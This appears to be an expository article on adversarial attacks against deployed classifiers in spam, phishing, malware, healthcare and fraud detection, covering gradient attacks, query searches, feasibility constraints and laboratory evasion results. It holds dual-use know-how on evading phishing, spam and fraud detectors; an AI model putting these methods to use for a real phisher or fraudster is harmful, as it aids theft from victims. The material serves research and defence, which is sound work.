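# Adversarial perturbations against deployed classifiers in security, healthcare and fraud detection

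## What a deployed classifier does and what an attacker can change

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a class, such as labeling an email as spam or legitimate, a scan as diseased or healthy, or a card payment as fraudulent or normal. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size or kind, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers have found perturbations that work against many kinds of model in many fields, but it is harder to tell whether these laboratory successes mean that a deployed system at a bank, hospital or mail provider will fail.

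A phisher impersonates a trusted party, such as a bank or a mail service, to get people's passwords or card numbers. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a detector that flagged 98 per cent of the phishing pages in its test set and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the legitimate ones. They then added a small row of images to the foot of phishing pages that imitate well-known brands, and kept the pages that now got past the detector. The change did little to warn the victim. People who saw these pages, and knew that the exercise was about phishing, recognised them about half the time, roughly as often as a comparison group recognised unaltered phishing pages. One participant took a Norton certificate on the page as a reason to trust it.

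### From score to label

In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model to fit examples whose labels people already know. Once deployed, the model usually produces a score for each new input, and the operator sets a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The spam filters of the early 2000s show the mechanism plainly. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

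score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A word that is more common in spam raises the score, and one that is more common in legitimate mail lowers it. The filter is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class. Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that the filter amounts to a list of weights and a threshold. They rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On that scale, adding a word with a weight of −0.01 lowers a message's score by a hundredth of that distance, and adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

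A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a harmless one that it flags. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so where to set it depends on how much harm each does. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated losing a legitimate email to the filter as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam reach the inbox. An operator who weighs errors this way sets the threshold high, so an attacker can evade the filter with smaller changes. Lowd and Meek let their filters block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, and found the filters easier to evade when they tried 5 per cent.

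Accuracy, the share of all inputs labelled correctly, hides most of this when the harmful class is rare. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9 per cent accurate and stops no fraud. A model with the error rates of the phishing detector above would flag 98 of the 100 frauds along with 3,996 honest payments, so about one alarm in 42 would be real, and its accuracy would be 96.0 per cent. If an attacker then found a way to get all 100 frauds through, accuracy would fall to 95.9 per cent, a drop too small to alert anyone monitoring only accuracy.

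High accuracy on old attacks can also mislead when a detector relies on traits that phishing messages usually have but do not need, because an attacker can drop those traits without weakening the attack. In *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection*, Panum, Hageman and colleagues (2020) argue that many detectors have this weakness. They note that published detectors report accuracy above 99.9 per cent, yet phishing is as common as ever.

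### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without changing the model. The attacker looks for an input that the model misclassifies. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data, which corrupts the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the two by the stage at which the attack happens, but early writing on spam used "poisoning" for both.

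Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried poisoning in the strict sense on a filter that retrained itself on every message it received, using its own verdict as the label. He sent it spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word, which diluted the weight of the words that indicate spam. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. Evasion is easier for most outsiders, because anyone who sends an email or makes a payment already supplies inputs to a classifier.

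How easy an attack is depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, sometimes the score and sometimes only the label. Grey-box attacks assume something in between, such as an attacker who knows which features a model uses but not how it weighs them. NIST considers that assumption important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. White-box tests establish the worst case, and NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical. An attacker who cannot query the target at all may still build a surrogate model and hope that a perturbation made on it also works on the target, which is called transfer.

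### Feature space and problem space

Software converts a web page or payment into numbers, called features, before the model receives it. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes 22 features that phishing detectors in the research literature compute from a page's code. One is based on the share of links, images and videos that come from another domain. The model receives this share as one of three values: −1 (probably benign) if it is below 0.15, +1 (probably phishing) if it is above 0.30, and 0 if it is in between.

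Feature space is the space of those numbers. Problem space is the set of real objects, such as pages, files and payments, that have to work. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 from a ratio in feature space must then build a page that has the lower ratio and still collects passwords. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this gap formally. A function φ turns an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). The attacker may be able to compute a perturbation δ such that x + δ gets the wrong label. But φ usually has no inverse, so there may be no object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. The attacker has to change the object itself and recompute its features, and the change often alters features the attacker didn't mean to alter.

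Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack:

- The change must be one that the attacker can actually make.
- The object must go on doing what it did before.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive whatever cleaning the system does before the model runs.

The last condition is easy to forget. Earlier researchers had disguised Android malware by adding entries to the app's list of requested permissions. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions would remove the disguise.

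A feasible attack is a perturbed input that is a valid object in its domain and changes only what the attacker controls. Many published attacks have not been shown to meet these conditions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes even attacks on real network packets for lacking any check that the altered traffic could still do harm. A success rate measured only in feature space is weak evidence about a deployed system until someone has built the corresponding objects.

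### Three settings

What the attacker controls differs a good deal between security, healthcare and fraud detection, and so does what happens after the label.

| | Security (phishing pages, malware) | Healthcare (scans, insurance claims) | Fraud detection (payments, applications) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A harmful page or file that passes as harmless | A finding that supports a false claim, or harm to a patient or hospital | A payment or application that goes through under false pretences |
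| What the attacker controls | Almost all of the page or file, as long as it still works | The pixels, given access to the image on its way to the model; for a dishonest provider, the entries on a claim | Amount, timing, merchant and number of payments, but not the bank's own records |
| Who or what acts on the label | Software that blocks or delivers, then the user | A clinician who can also look at the scan; an insurer, for claims | Software that approves or declines, then investigators for flagged cases |
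| What an error costs | A miss: a stolen password or an infected machine. A false alarm: lost mail or a blocked site | A miss: untreated disease. A false alarm: needless tests or treatment | A miss: the money. A false alarm: a declined customer and an investigator's time |

In security and fraud detection, attackers produce the input themselves, as when a phisher writes a web page or a fraudster makes a payment. In healthcare, a scan comes from the hospital's own machine and the patient seldom gains from a wrong reading, so the attacker has to be an intruder, an insider or a provider who profits from the label. An operational failure is harm that the whole system was meant to prevent but did not. A wrong label is not enough to cause one in any of the three settings, because a person or another safeguard stands between the label and the harm.

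### Spam, 2002 to 2005

Spammers were attacking classifiers before there was much research on the subject. The programmer Paul Graham made the case for Bayesian spam filters in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, he reported that spammers had begun writing emails to get past these filters (Graham, 2003). He said there were only two ways to do this, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones, and spammers were trying both. His own filter still stopped over 99.7 per cent of spam. He thought this was because the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, which differ from one recipient to the next and which a spammer has no way to find out. Padding with good words still appears in the hidden text of recent phishing emails.

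For a talk at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, Graham-Cumming tested whether adding words to spam would get it past a filter. Only 0.04 per cent of the messages padded with random words got through. Padding worked better when the sender had feedback. Each test message carried a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from the results which words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that worked. That is a lot of messages to send to one user, and the method fails if the mail program does not load remote images.

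In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game. A spam that got through was worth 20 units to its sender, and each added word cost 1. On a collection of 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages, with the mildest of their penalties for false positives, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams. When the sender could add up to 20 well-chosen words, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the sender's best move missed 93. These results assume that each player knew the other's costs and that the sender knew the filter exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice. In one version played over many rounds, the game never settled. Words that spammers overused came to indicate spam, fell out of use, and then no longer indicated it.

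In 2005, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker is all-knowing. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Adding 112 words that were common in news articles and rare in spam got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, without any queries. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 words, but had to make about 62,000 queries.

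Attacks that used queries reduced the amount of spam the original filters blocked by 63 to almost 100 per cent. After retraining on examples of the attacks, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the tests of the retrained filters used the old word lists. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Lowd and Meek concluded from this work that no spam filter is safe, while Graham-Cumming, who reviewed the evidence in 2006, judged the attacks real but either impractical or easy to defeat. He also noticed that firms selling Bayesian filters tended to say the attacks failed, while their competitors said they worked. The results are compatible with both views. Much depends on whether the sender gets feedback and how often the operator retrains the filter. Neither is a property of the classifier itself,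 so laboratory tests of the classifier don't measure them.

Research on adversarial perturbations grew quickly after 2013. That year, according to NIST, the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found a general way to compute perturbations by following the gradient of a mathematical objective. Szegedy's group applied it to neural networks that recognise images. A network could put an altered image in a different class even when a person saw no change. Images became the standard test case, and researchers came to call a perturbation "small" if people couldn't see it.

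### What counts as small

A perturbation δ to a medical scan has to fool the model without the clinician noticing, so researchers cap its size, for example by letting no pixel value change by more than a fixed amount ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε).

Limiting the size of a change makes little sense for a program file, because nobody looks at the bytes and an attacker can add a great many of them if the program still runs as before. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider a cap on distance in feature space less relevant for such attacks than a test that the program still functions. A phishing page has to work and also convince users, so Montaruli and colleagues only make code changes that alter neither its behaviour nor its appearance. Even where appearance matters, the amount of visible change is a poor guide to whether users will become suspicious. Participants in Yuan and colleagues' study recognised 85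 per cent of the phishing pages with added typos, which alter very little of the screen, but an added background image made them no more suspicious than usual.

For a payment, small means cheap. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measure a perturbation by what it costs the attacker:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the input that the attacker would ideally send, x is the one actually sent, and aᵢ is how much the attacker loses by moving feature i by one unit. Their example is a card thief who forgoes certain purchases, which lowers both the risk of detection and the amount stolen. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title as Dalvi and colleagues' work, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and make several smaller ones instead. The smaller payments look nothing like the original and don't need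 to. Dalvi and colleagues' rule for the spammer also applies to the thief, who changes the input only if the change costs less than the wrong label is worth. If thieves can evade a fraud model only by stealing a tenth as much, the model has prevented most of the loss, even if it mislabels every one of their payments.

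## Theory: why a small change can flip a decision

The naive Bayes spam filter is a linear classifier, which means it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Some fraud, credit and malware models do the same with other features. Because the score is a sum, a thousand changes, each too small to matter alone, can together change the label.

### The linear case

A linear classifier computes the score

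s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. In logistic regression, a standard linear model, s is the log-odds of the harmful class, so the probability of that class is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may move each feature by at most ε. Moving feature i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. The attacker therefore does best to lower every feature with a positive weight by ε and raise every feature with a negative weight by ε. Each feature then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, and the whole change is

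Δs = −ε Σ |wᵢ|

In a fraud model with 1,000 features, each with a weight of ±0.01, changing one feature by ε = 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001. Changing all of them in the direction that lowers the score moves it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. A payment with log-odds of +0.8 (a 69 per cent probability of fraud) then drops to −0.2 (45 per cent). It now passes if the bank flags payments above 50 per cent, but with a threshold of 30 per cent the attacker has to raise ε to about 0.165.

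Random errors of the same size have almost no effect on the score because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.03. A model can therefore perform well on noisy data and still be easy to attack.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this derivation to explain why adversarial perturbations exist. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n features, the score moves by εmn, although no feature changes by more than ε. This shift grows with the number of features unless the weights shrink at least as fast. The paper's experiment used a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With ε at 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. A change of that size is visible, but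 people can still read the digits.

### Following the gradient

A neural network passes its input through several layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function between layers, so no feature has one fixed weight. The attacker can still estimate how the output would respond to a slight change in each feature. Attackers usually measure this response with the loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the output of a model with parameters θ for input x moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature of x increases. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the input instead of the parameters.

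Close to x, the loss is approximately linear, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best change under a cap of ε per feature is then the one from the linear case, with the sign turned round because the attacker now wants to raise the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, and it takes one gradient calculation. Again with ε at 0.25, it made one neural network misclassify 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, as the error rate on the attacked digits was still 86.2 per cent or more. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time.

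The approximation gets worse further from x, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. This is projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π, the projection, moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. When ε caps the change to each feature, the projection clips each feature to within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01, four steps upward would take it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a second clip keeps values within the range the format permits, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image.

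Projected gradient descent could get stuck at a poor solution when it searches for an adversarial perturbation. To find out how often this happens, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended in many different places, but nearly all reached about the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients would do much better. If so, a model that withstands projected gradient descent should also withstand other gradient-based attacks, which is why the method became a standard test. They could not rule out rare, much worse perturbations that the search had missed. A failed attack therefore shows only that one search found nothing, and a better search may still succeed.

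### Three ways to measure a change

The cap used so far limits the largest change to any one feature. An attacker may face a different limit, and the best attack depends on which limit applies. The table shows the size of the change in the fraud example, where all 1,000 features moved by 0.1, under the three usual measures, called norms.

| Norm | What it limits | Best use of the budget against a linear score | Size of the change in the example |
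|---|---|---|---|
| ‖δ‖₀ | How many features change | Change the features that can move the score most | 1,000 |
| ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) | Total change | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | 3.2 |
| ‖δ‖∞ | Largest change to one feature | Change every feature by the full ε | 0.1 |

The change is tiny when measured by the largest shift in any one feature, but it alters every feature. If the attacker could alter only 10 features, each would have to move by 10 to shift the score as far. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a version of the fast gradient method for a cap on total change, which divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each component.

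These norms suit pixels, which all share one scale, much better than they suit tables of customer records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of changing a person's status from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but the record now describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to refuse. Features also have different units, so a change of 1 in an age in years is not comparable to a change of 1 in an amount in euros. In *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks that process tables, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) divide each numerical change by the range of its feature before taking the largest. They also try to limit the number of features changed, because they expect each one to require separate work from the attacker.

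### Search without gradients

Gradients don't help an attacker find a small change that flips a decision tree's output. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a payment is above 500 euros, and gives the same score to every input that ends up at the same leaf. Raising the payment from 430 to 440 euros crosses no threshold, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. At 500 euros the score jumps, and the gradient is undefined. Fraud and credit models often add up the scores of hundreds of trees, which makes the jumps smaller, but the score is still constant between them. An attacker who has the whole model can read the thresholds from it, but anyone else has to search by trial and error.

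The difficulty depends on what the model returns for each trial. If it returns a score that varies smoothly with the input, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature slightly at a time, which takes 1,001 queries per step for a model with 1,000 features. Such small changes usually have no effect on the output of a tree-based model, so the attacker needs larger ones. An evolutionary search, for example, keeps a pool of altered inputs, changes them at random, discards those that rate poorly for the attacker, and repeats the process with the rest. Dyrmishi and colleagues say such searches require many evaluations of the model. The advantage of these searches is that the attacker chooses how to rate the inputs, and can penalize large changes or changes that break a rule of the data.

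An attacker who sees only labels gets no sign of progress until the label flips. One way round this is to start from an input that already has the wanted label, such as an ordinary payment, and move it towards the fraudulent one for as long as the label holds. Halving the distance ten times locates the boundary along that line to within a thousandth of the line's length, and the attacker can then look for a boundary point closer to the fraudulent payment. This takes many queries, as Lowd and Meek's 62,000 to a spam filter suggest. Limits on the number of requests, slow responses and monitoring for suspicious patterns all make the attack harder, and Dyrmishi and colleagues list them among the practical conditions that a realistic study has to consider. An attacker with a surrogate model can avoid many of these queries by computing gradients on the surrogate, provided that the result transfers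 to the target.

### Constraints inside the search

A fraudster can choose the amount of a payment but not the age of the stolen account. Researchers build this into the search with a mask, a list m that holds 1 for each feature the attacker controls and 0 for each one that has to stay as it is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α m ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The symbol ⊙ means that each step is multiplied by its entry in the mask, so the fixed features do not change. If the fraudster in the example controls only 300 of the 1,000 features, the score falls by at most 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. The probability of fraud is then 62 per cent, and the bank still flags the payment.

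Besides enforcing the cap, the projection Π can return each candidate to the set of valid records, for example by rounding a count to a whole number or keeping an age within its range. Relations between features, such as a rule that ties loan size to the applicant's income, are harder to restore. Rounding can also undo the search, because a step of 0.2 in a count of payments is lost when the count is rounded.

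At each step, the attack in *CaFA* scales the change to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and clips every value to its permitted range. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over successive steps and picks the category they point to most strongly, which avoids half-finished changes from one category to another. The attack stops when the model gives the wrong label. A further routine then freezes the least useful feature and repeats the attack, one feature at a time, until it can freeze no more.

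The program enforces relations between features last, using rules it extracted from the training data beforehand. In one example, a record describes an impossible web page, with links that are all empty even though a fifth of them lead to other sites. A solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical rules, repairs such a record by changing as few features as it can. The classifier may then label the repaired record correctly, so Ben-Tov and colleagues report a feasible success rate, which counts a record only if the classifier mislabels it and it obeys the rules.

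Rules of this kind protect models less than earlier work suggested. Sheatsley and colleagues found feasible success rates of at most 60.0 per cent and concluded that the constraints made models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6 per cent under the same type of rule with a search designed for tabular data, so much of the apparent protection had come from a weak attack. The mask protects more reliably, because even a better search cannot change a feature that the attacker doesn't control.

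A record that obeys every known rule is only a list of numbers, and building the real object it describes changes other features too. For instance, adding one function call to a program also means adding its parameters and the code it depends on, which have their own features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as x + δ + η, where η stands for these side effects. These effects don't follow the gradient and may help or hurt the attack. In the fraud example, side effects worth +0.3 would raise the score from −0.2 back to +0.1, and the attack would fail. Attackers can allow for this by choosing a δ that moves the score well past the threshold.

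Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results about the gap between the feature space and the problem space:

- If no perturbation in feature space works within the constraints, no real object will work either.
- If one does work, and the attacker can alter the object so that its features take any permitted values, a real object that works is certain to exist.

An attacker with access to an image file can change each pixel separately, which gives them nearly full control over the classifier's input features. Attackers usually have less control over the features of programs and web pages, though they can limit the search to any features they can set freely. Finding a change in feature space that flips the decision is therefore much better evidence of a practical attack for an image classifier than for a malware detector. Failing to find one is informative for both, as long as the constraints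 are right and the search was thorough.

### Why trained models have this weakness

Researchers know how to find adversarial perturbations but disagree about why training produces models that are vulnerable to them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews a dozen years of proposed explanations and finds no consensus. The main explanations are that networks are too linear, that they rely on fragile features, and that they are trained on too little data for the number of dimensions.

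**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train, and that the networks inherit the weakness of linear models. The main evidence is the success of their one-step attack. But attacks that take many steps do better, which would not happen if networks were linear around each input. Results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also suggest that networks are not linear. A step 16 times as large would move a linear model's score 16 times as far, but *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that the error rate under the one-step attack stayed between about 63 and 69 per cent as the step size ε rose from 2 to 32 on the 255-point scale.

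*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity by calculating where a network's output changes from one linear piece to another. An ordinary input and its perturbed version lay on different pieces, and there were more boundaries between pieces in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out local linearity as a full explanation for neural networks. The derivation still holds for logistic regression and other models that are linear by construction, some of which are in service.

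**Useful but fragile features.** On this view, adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that really do predict the correct label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. Training rewards any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see and that a small change can reverse.

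The central experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each training image until an ordinary network put it in another class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. When the wrong classes were random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Ordinary training gave 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. When every image of one class got the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must have contained features that help to classify real images. If different models learn the same fragile features, that would also help to explain why adversarial examples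 transfer between models.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept the experiment but dispute its significance. They repeated it with methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. On a larger set of photographs, a model trained by one of these methods on only the fragile features reached 7 per cent of the accuracy it reached when trained on natural images. With ordinary labelled training, the figure was 65 per cent. They conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of learning. They also found that models trained on Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" data set, which was meant to exclude those features, were not reliably robust to stronger attacks.

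The dispute matters less to operators than it might seem, because most classifiers in security and fraud detection learn from labelled examples, and an attacker can exploit a shortcut as readily as a real feature. Panum and colleagues make a similar complaint about phishing detectors, which they say rely on traits that phishing does not need. Reliance on such features is unlikely to explain every adversarial perturbation, though. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite some, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not use them.

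A training set can be large enough to make a classifier accurate but too small to make it robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple case in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions. They chose the overlap between the clouds so that one labelled example is enough for 99 per cent accuracy. If an attacker can change each feature by up to a fixed amount ε, the number of examples needed for the same accuracy grows roughly as √d, whatever the model or training method. With 100 times as many features, a learner needs about 10 times as many examples.

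Their experiments with adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with the correct labels, fit the theory. On CIFAR-10 the network learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images, but on new images it was right only 47 per cent of the time under attack, compared with about 87 per cent without one. The problem persists, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes how further adversarial training can keep improving results on the training data while making them worse on test data.

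The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that take only two values, and there a simple rounding step removed the need for extra examples. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also stresses that the number of examples needed varies with the distribution. The extra examples don't have to be labelled, either. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates the result for the round clouds and shows that about √d unlabelled points can close the gap. That could matter for fraud and phishing, where unlabelled cases are plentiful and confirmed ones are scarce, but the proof covers only two round clouds, so it doesn't show how much unlabelled data would help in practice.

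According to a related group of theorems, nearly every point in a space with enough dimensions lies close to a boundary, so adversarial perturbations must exist for any model. The proofs assume that the examples of each class spread fairly evenly through the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 networks and the same pictures at several resolutions. Real images were far from meeting this assumption. Each class filled such a tiny part of the space that one well-known formula for the minimum probability of a successful attack gave a negative number, which is uninformative because no probability can be below zero.

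Attacks nevertheless became easier by one measure as the resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network that classified pictures of seeds, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell about 30-fold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the number of pixel values rose 39-fold, so the total squared change did not fall. Whether attacks on this network got easier therefore depends on the norm used to measure the change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

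Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of all inputs that a network confidently puts in a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class varied in about 10 to 20. Most of the inputs the network accepts as a cat look like noise to a person, and there are so many that any picture of something else has one nearby. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust. The only derivation behind this correlation concerns an idealised shape, but the explanation fits the data better than the older theorems do. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add a mechanism inside the network. A network that stores more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so a change aimed at one also disturbs others. They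 showed in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, and present it as a complement to the other explanations.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The phishing model that Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked uses 10 features, and its counterparts for bank marketing and income use 11 and 13. Arguments that rely on inputs having thousands of dimensions can hardly explain why those models fail. In a model that small, each feature has a large effect on the decision, and the most important factors are which features the attacker can change and how far.

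### Access and harm

Every formula in this section assumes that the attacker can already give the model a chosen input. Computing the gradient also requires the model's parameters or a good surrogate, and a query search requires thousands of answers from the model without anyone blocking the queries. Someone who knows which records a fraudster can influence has to supply the mask. One can prove mathematically that a harmful perturbation of a chest scan exists, but whether an outsider can reach the scan before the model reads it depends on the hospital's network.

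The formulas also measure only the classifier's error. The loss L depends on how far the model's output is from the correct answer, so the same error gives the same loss whether the misclassified payment is for 5 euros or 5,000. It doesn't account for the possibility that an investigator might have caught the payment anyway, or for how much the thief gave up to get it through.

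## Laboratory attacks on phishing and malware detectors

A phishing detector gets most of its evidence from the attacker, who writes the page, picks its address and supplies its images. In laboratory tests, detectors have caught between none and nearly all of the pages that researchers altered. The result depends heavily on what the researchers let the attacker know and which changes they tried.

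### What phishing detectors read

Detectors read a page's address, its code, a screenshot of it, or some combination of these.

| Evidence | Typical warning signs | Changes that leave the page working | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Great length, odd characters, many subdomains, a new domain | A shorter address or a different path | Other organisations record the domain's age and popularity |
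| Page code | Many links to other domains, hidden elements, forms that send data elsewhere | Invisible links or text, or the same function written differently | The form has to work and the page has to look right |
| Screenshot | A known logo on a site that doesn't belong to the brand | Small changes to the logo or other pixels | Victims have to recognise the brand |

Attackers can change a phishing page's code most freely, because a browser shows visitors only part of it. A phisher can add hundreds of links that nobody will see. Addresses are less flexible, since a misspelt domain works only if the phisher registers it.

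### What a phisher can do cheaply

Most phishing attempts fail, and a page that gets past a detector is useful only until someone reports it. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) argued in *SpacePhish* that phishers therefore have little reason to spend days studying one detector, and proposed testing the attacks that would be practical for a phisher. Their standard attacker knows a few of the features that detectors commonly use but nothing else about the model, and never sees its output.

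In 2024 the same three researchers, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, published an extended version, *Multi-SpacePhish*. They trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of three algorithms, three feature sets and two collections of pages. The algorithms were logistic regression, a convolutional neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The features came from a page's address, its code or both. One collection, DeltaPhish, has 5,511 legitimate pages and 1,012 phishing pages. From the other, Zenodo, they drew 2,000 of each.

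The 12 attacks came from four kinds of attacker, each of whom targeted the address, the code or both:

- The cheap attacker shortens the address and either adds 50 invisible links or rewrites the existing ones.
- A better-informed attacker does the same but knows the thresholds that the detector uses to compute the targeted features.
- An intruder can tamper with the software that turns the page into features.
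- A deeper intruder can overwrite the features just before the model reads them.

For each collection, the researchers altered 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different training data. The table gives the share of pages that detectors using both address and code caught when the attacker targeted both.

| Collection and algorithm | No attack | Cheap | Knows thresholds | Tampers with feature software | Overwrites features |
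|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| DeltaPhish, neural network | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| DeltaPhish, random forest | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| DeltaPhish, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

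The paper's summary says low-effort attacks reduced performance by 3 to 10 per cent, but individual results varied much more widely. The drop for the random forest on Zenodo could have been chance (p = 0.22), while logistic regression, the simplest of the three algorithms, missed about two thirds of the pages in both collections. Some low-effort changes made pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only addresses caught 56 per cent of the original DeltaPhish pages and 84 per cent after the attacker had shortened their addresses.

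Knowing more about the detector did not always help the attacker. The DeltaPhish random forest caught 77 per cent of pages from a less-informed attacker who added 50 links, and 92 per cent from one who knew the thresholds. The better-informed attacker probably did worse because they added only enough links to cross one threshold, whereas adding 50 links also shifted other features.

The last two columns relate to an earlier criticism by Pierazzi and colleagues, that attacks in feature space may produce features no real page has. *Multi-SpacePhish* argues that this doesn't matter if the attacker can write to the detector's internal data. The argument is valid, but an attacker with that much access could probably change the verdict directly, so the figures near zero are weak evidence of how well the model resists a phisher. *Multi-SpacePhish* also describes such access as very unlikely in phishing.

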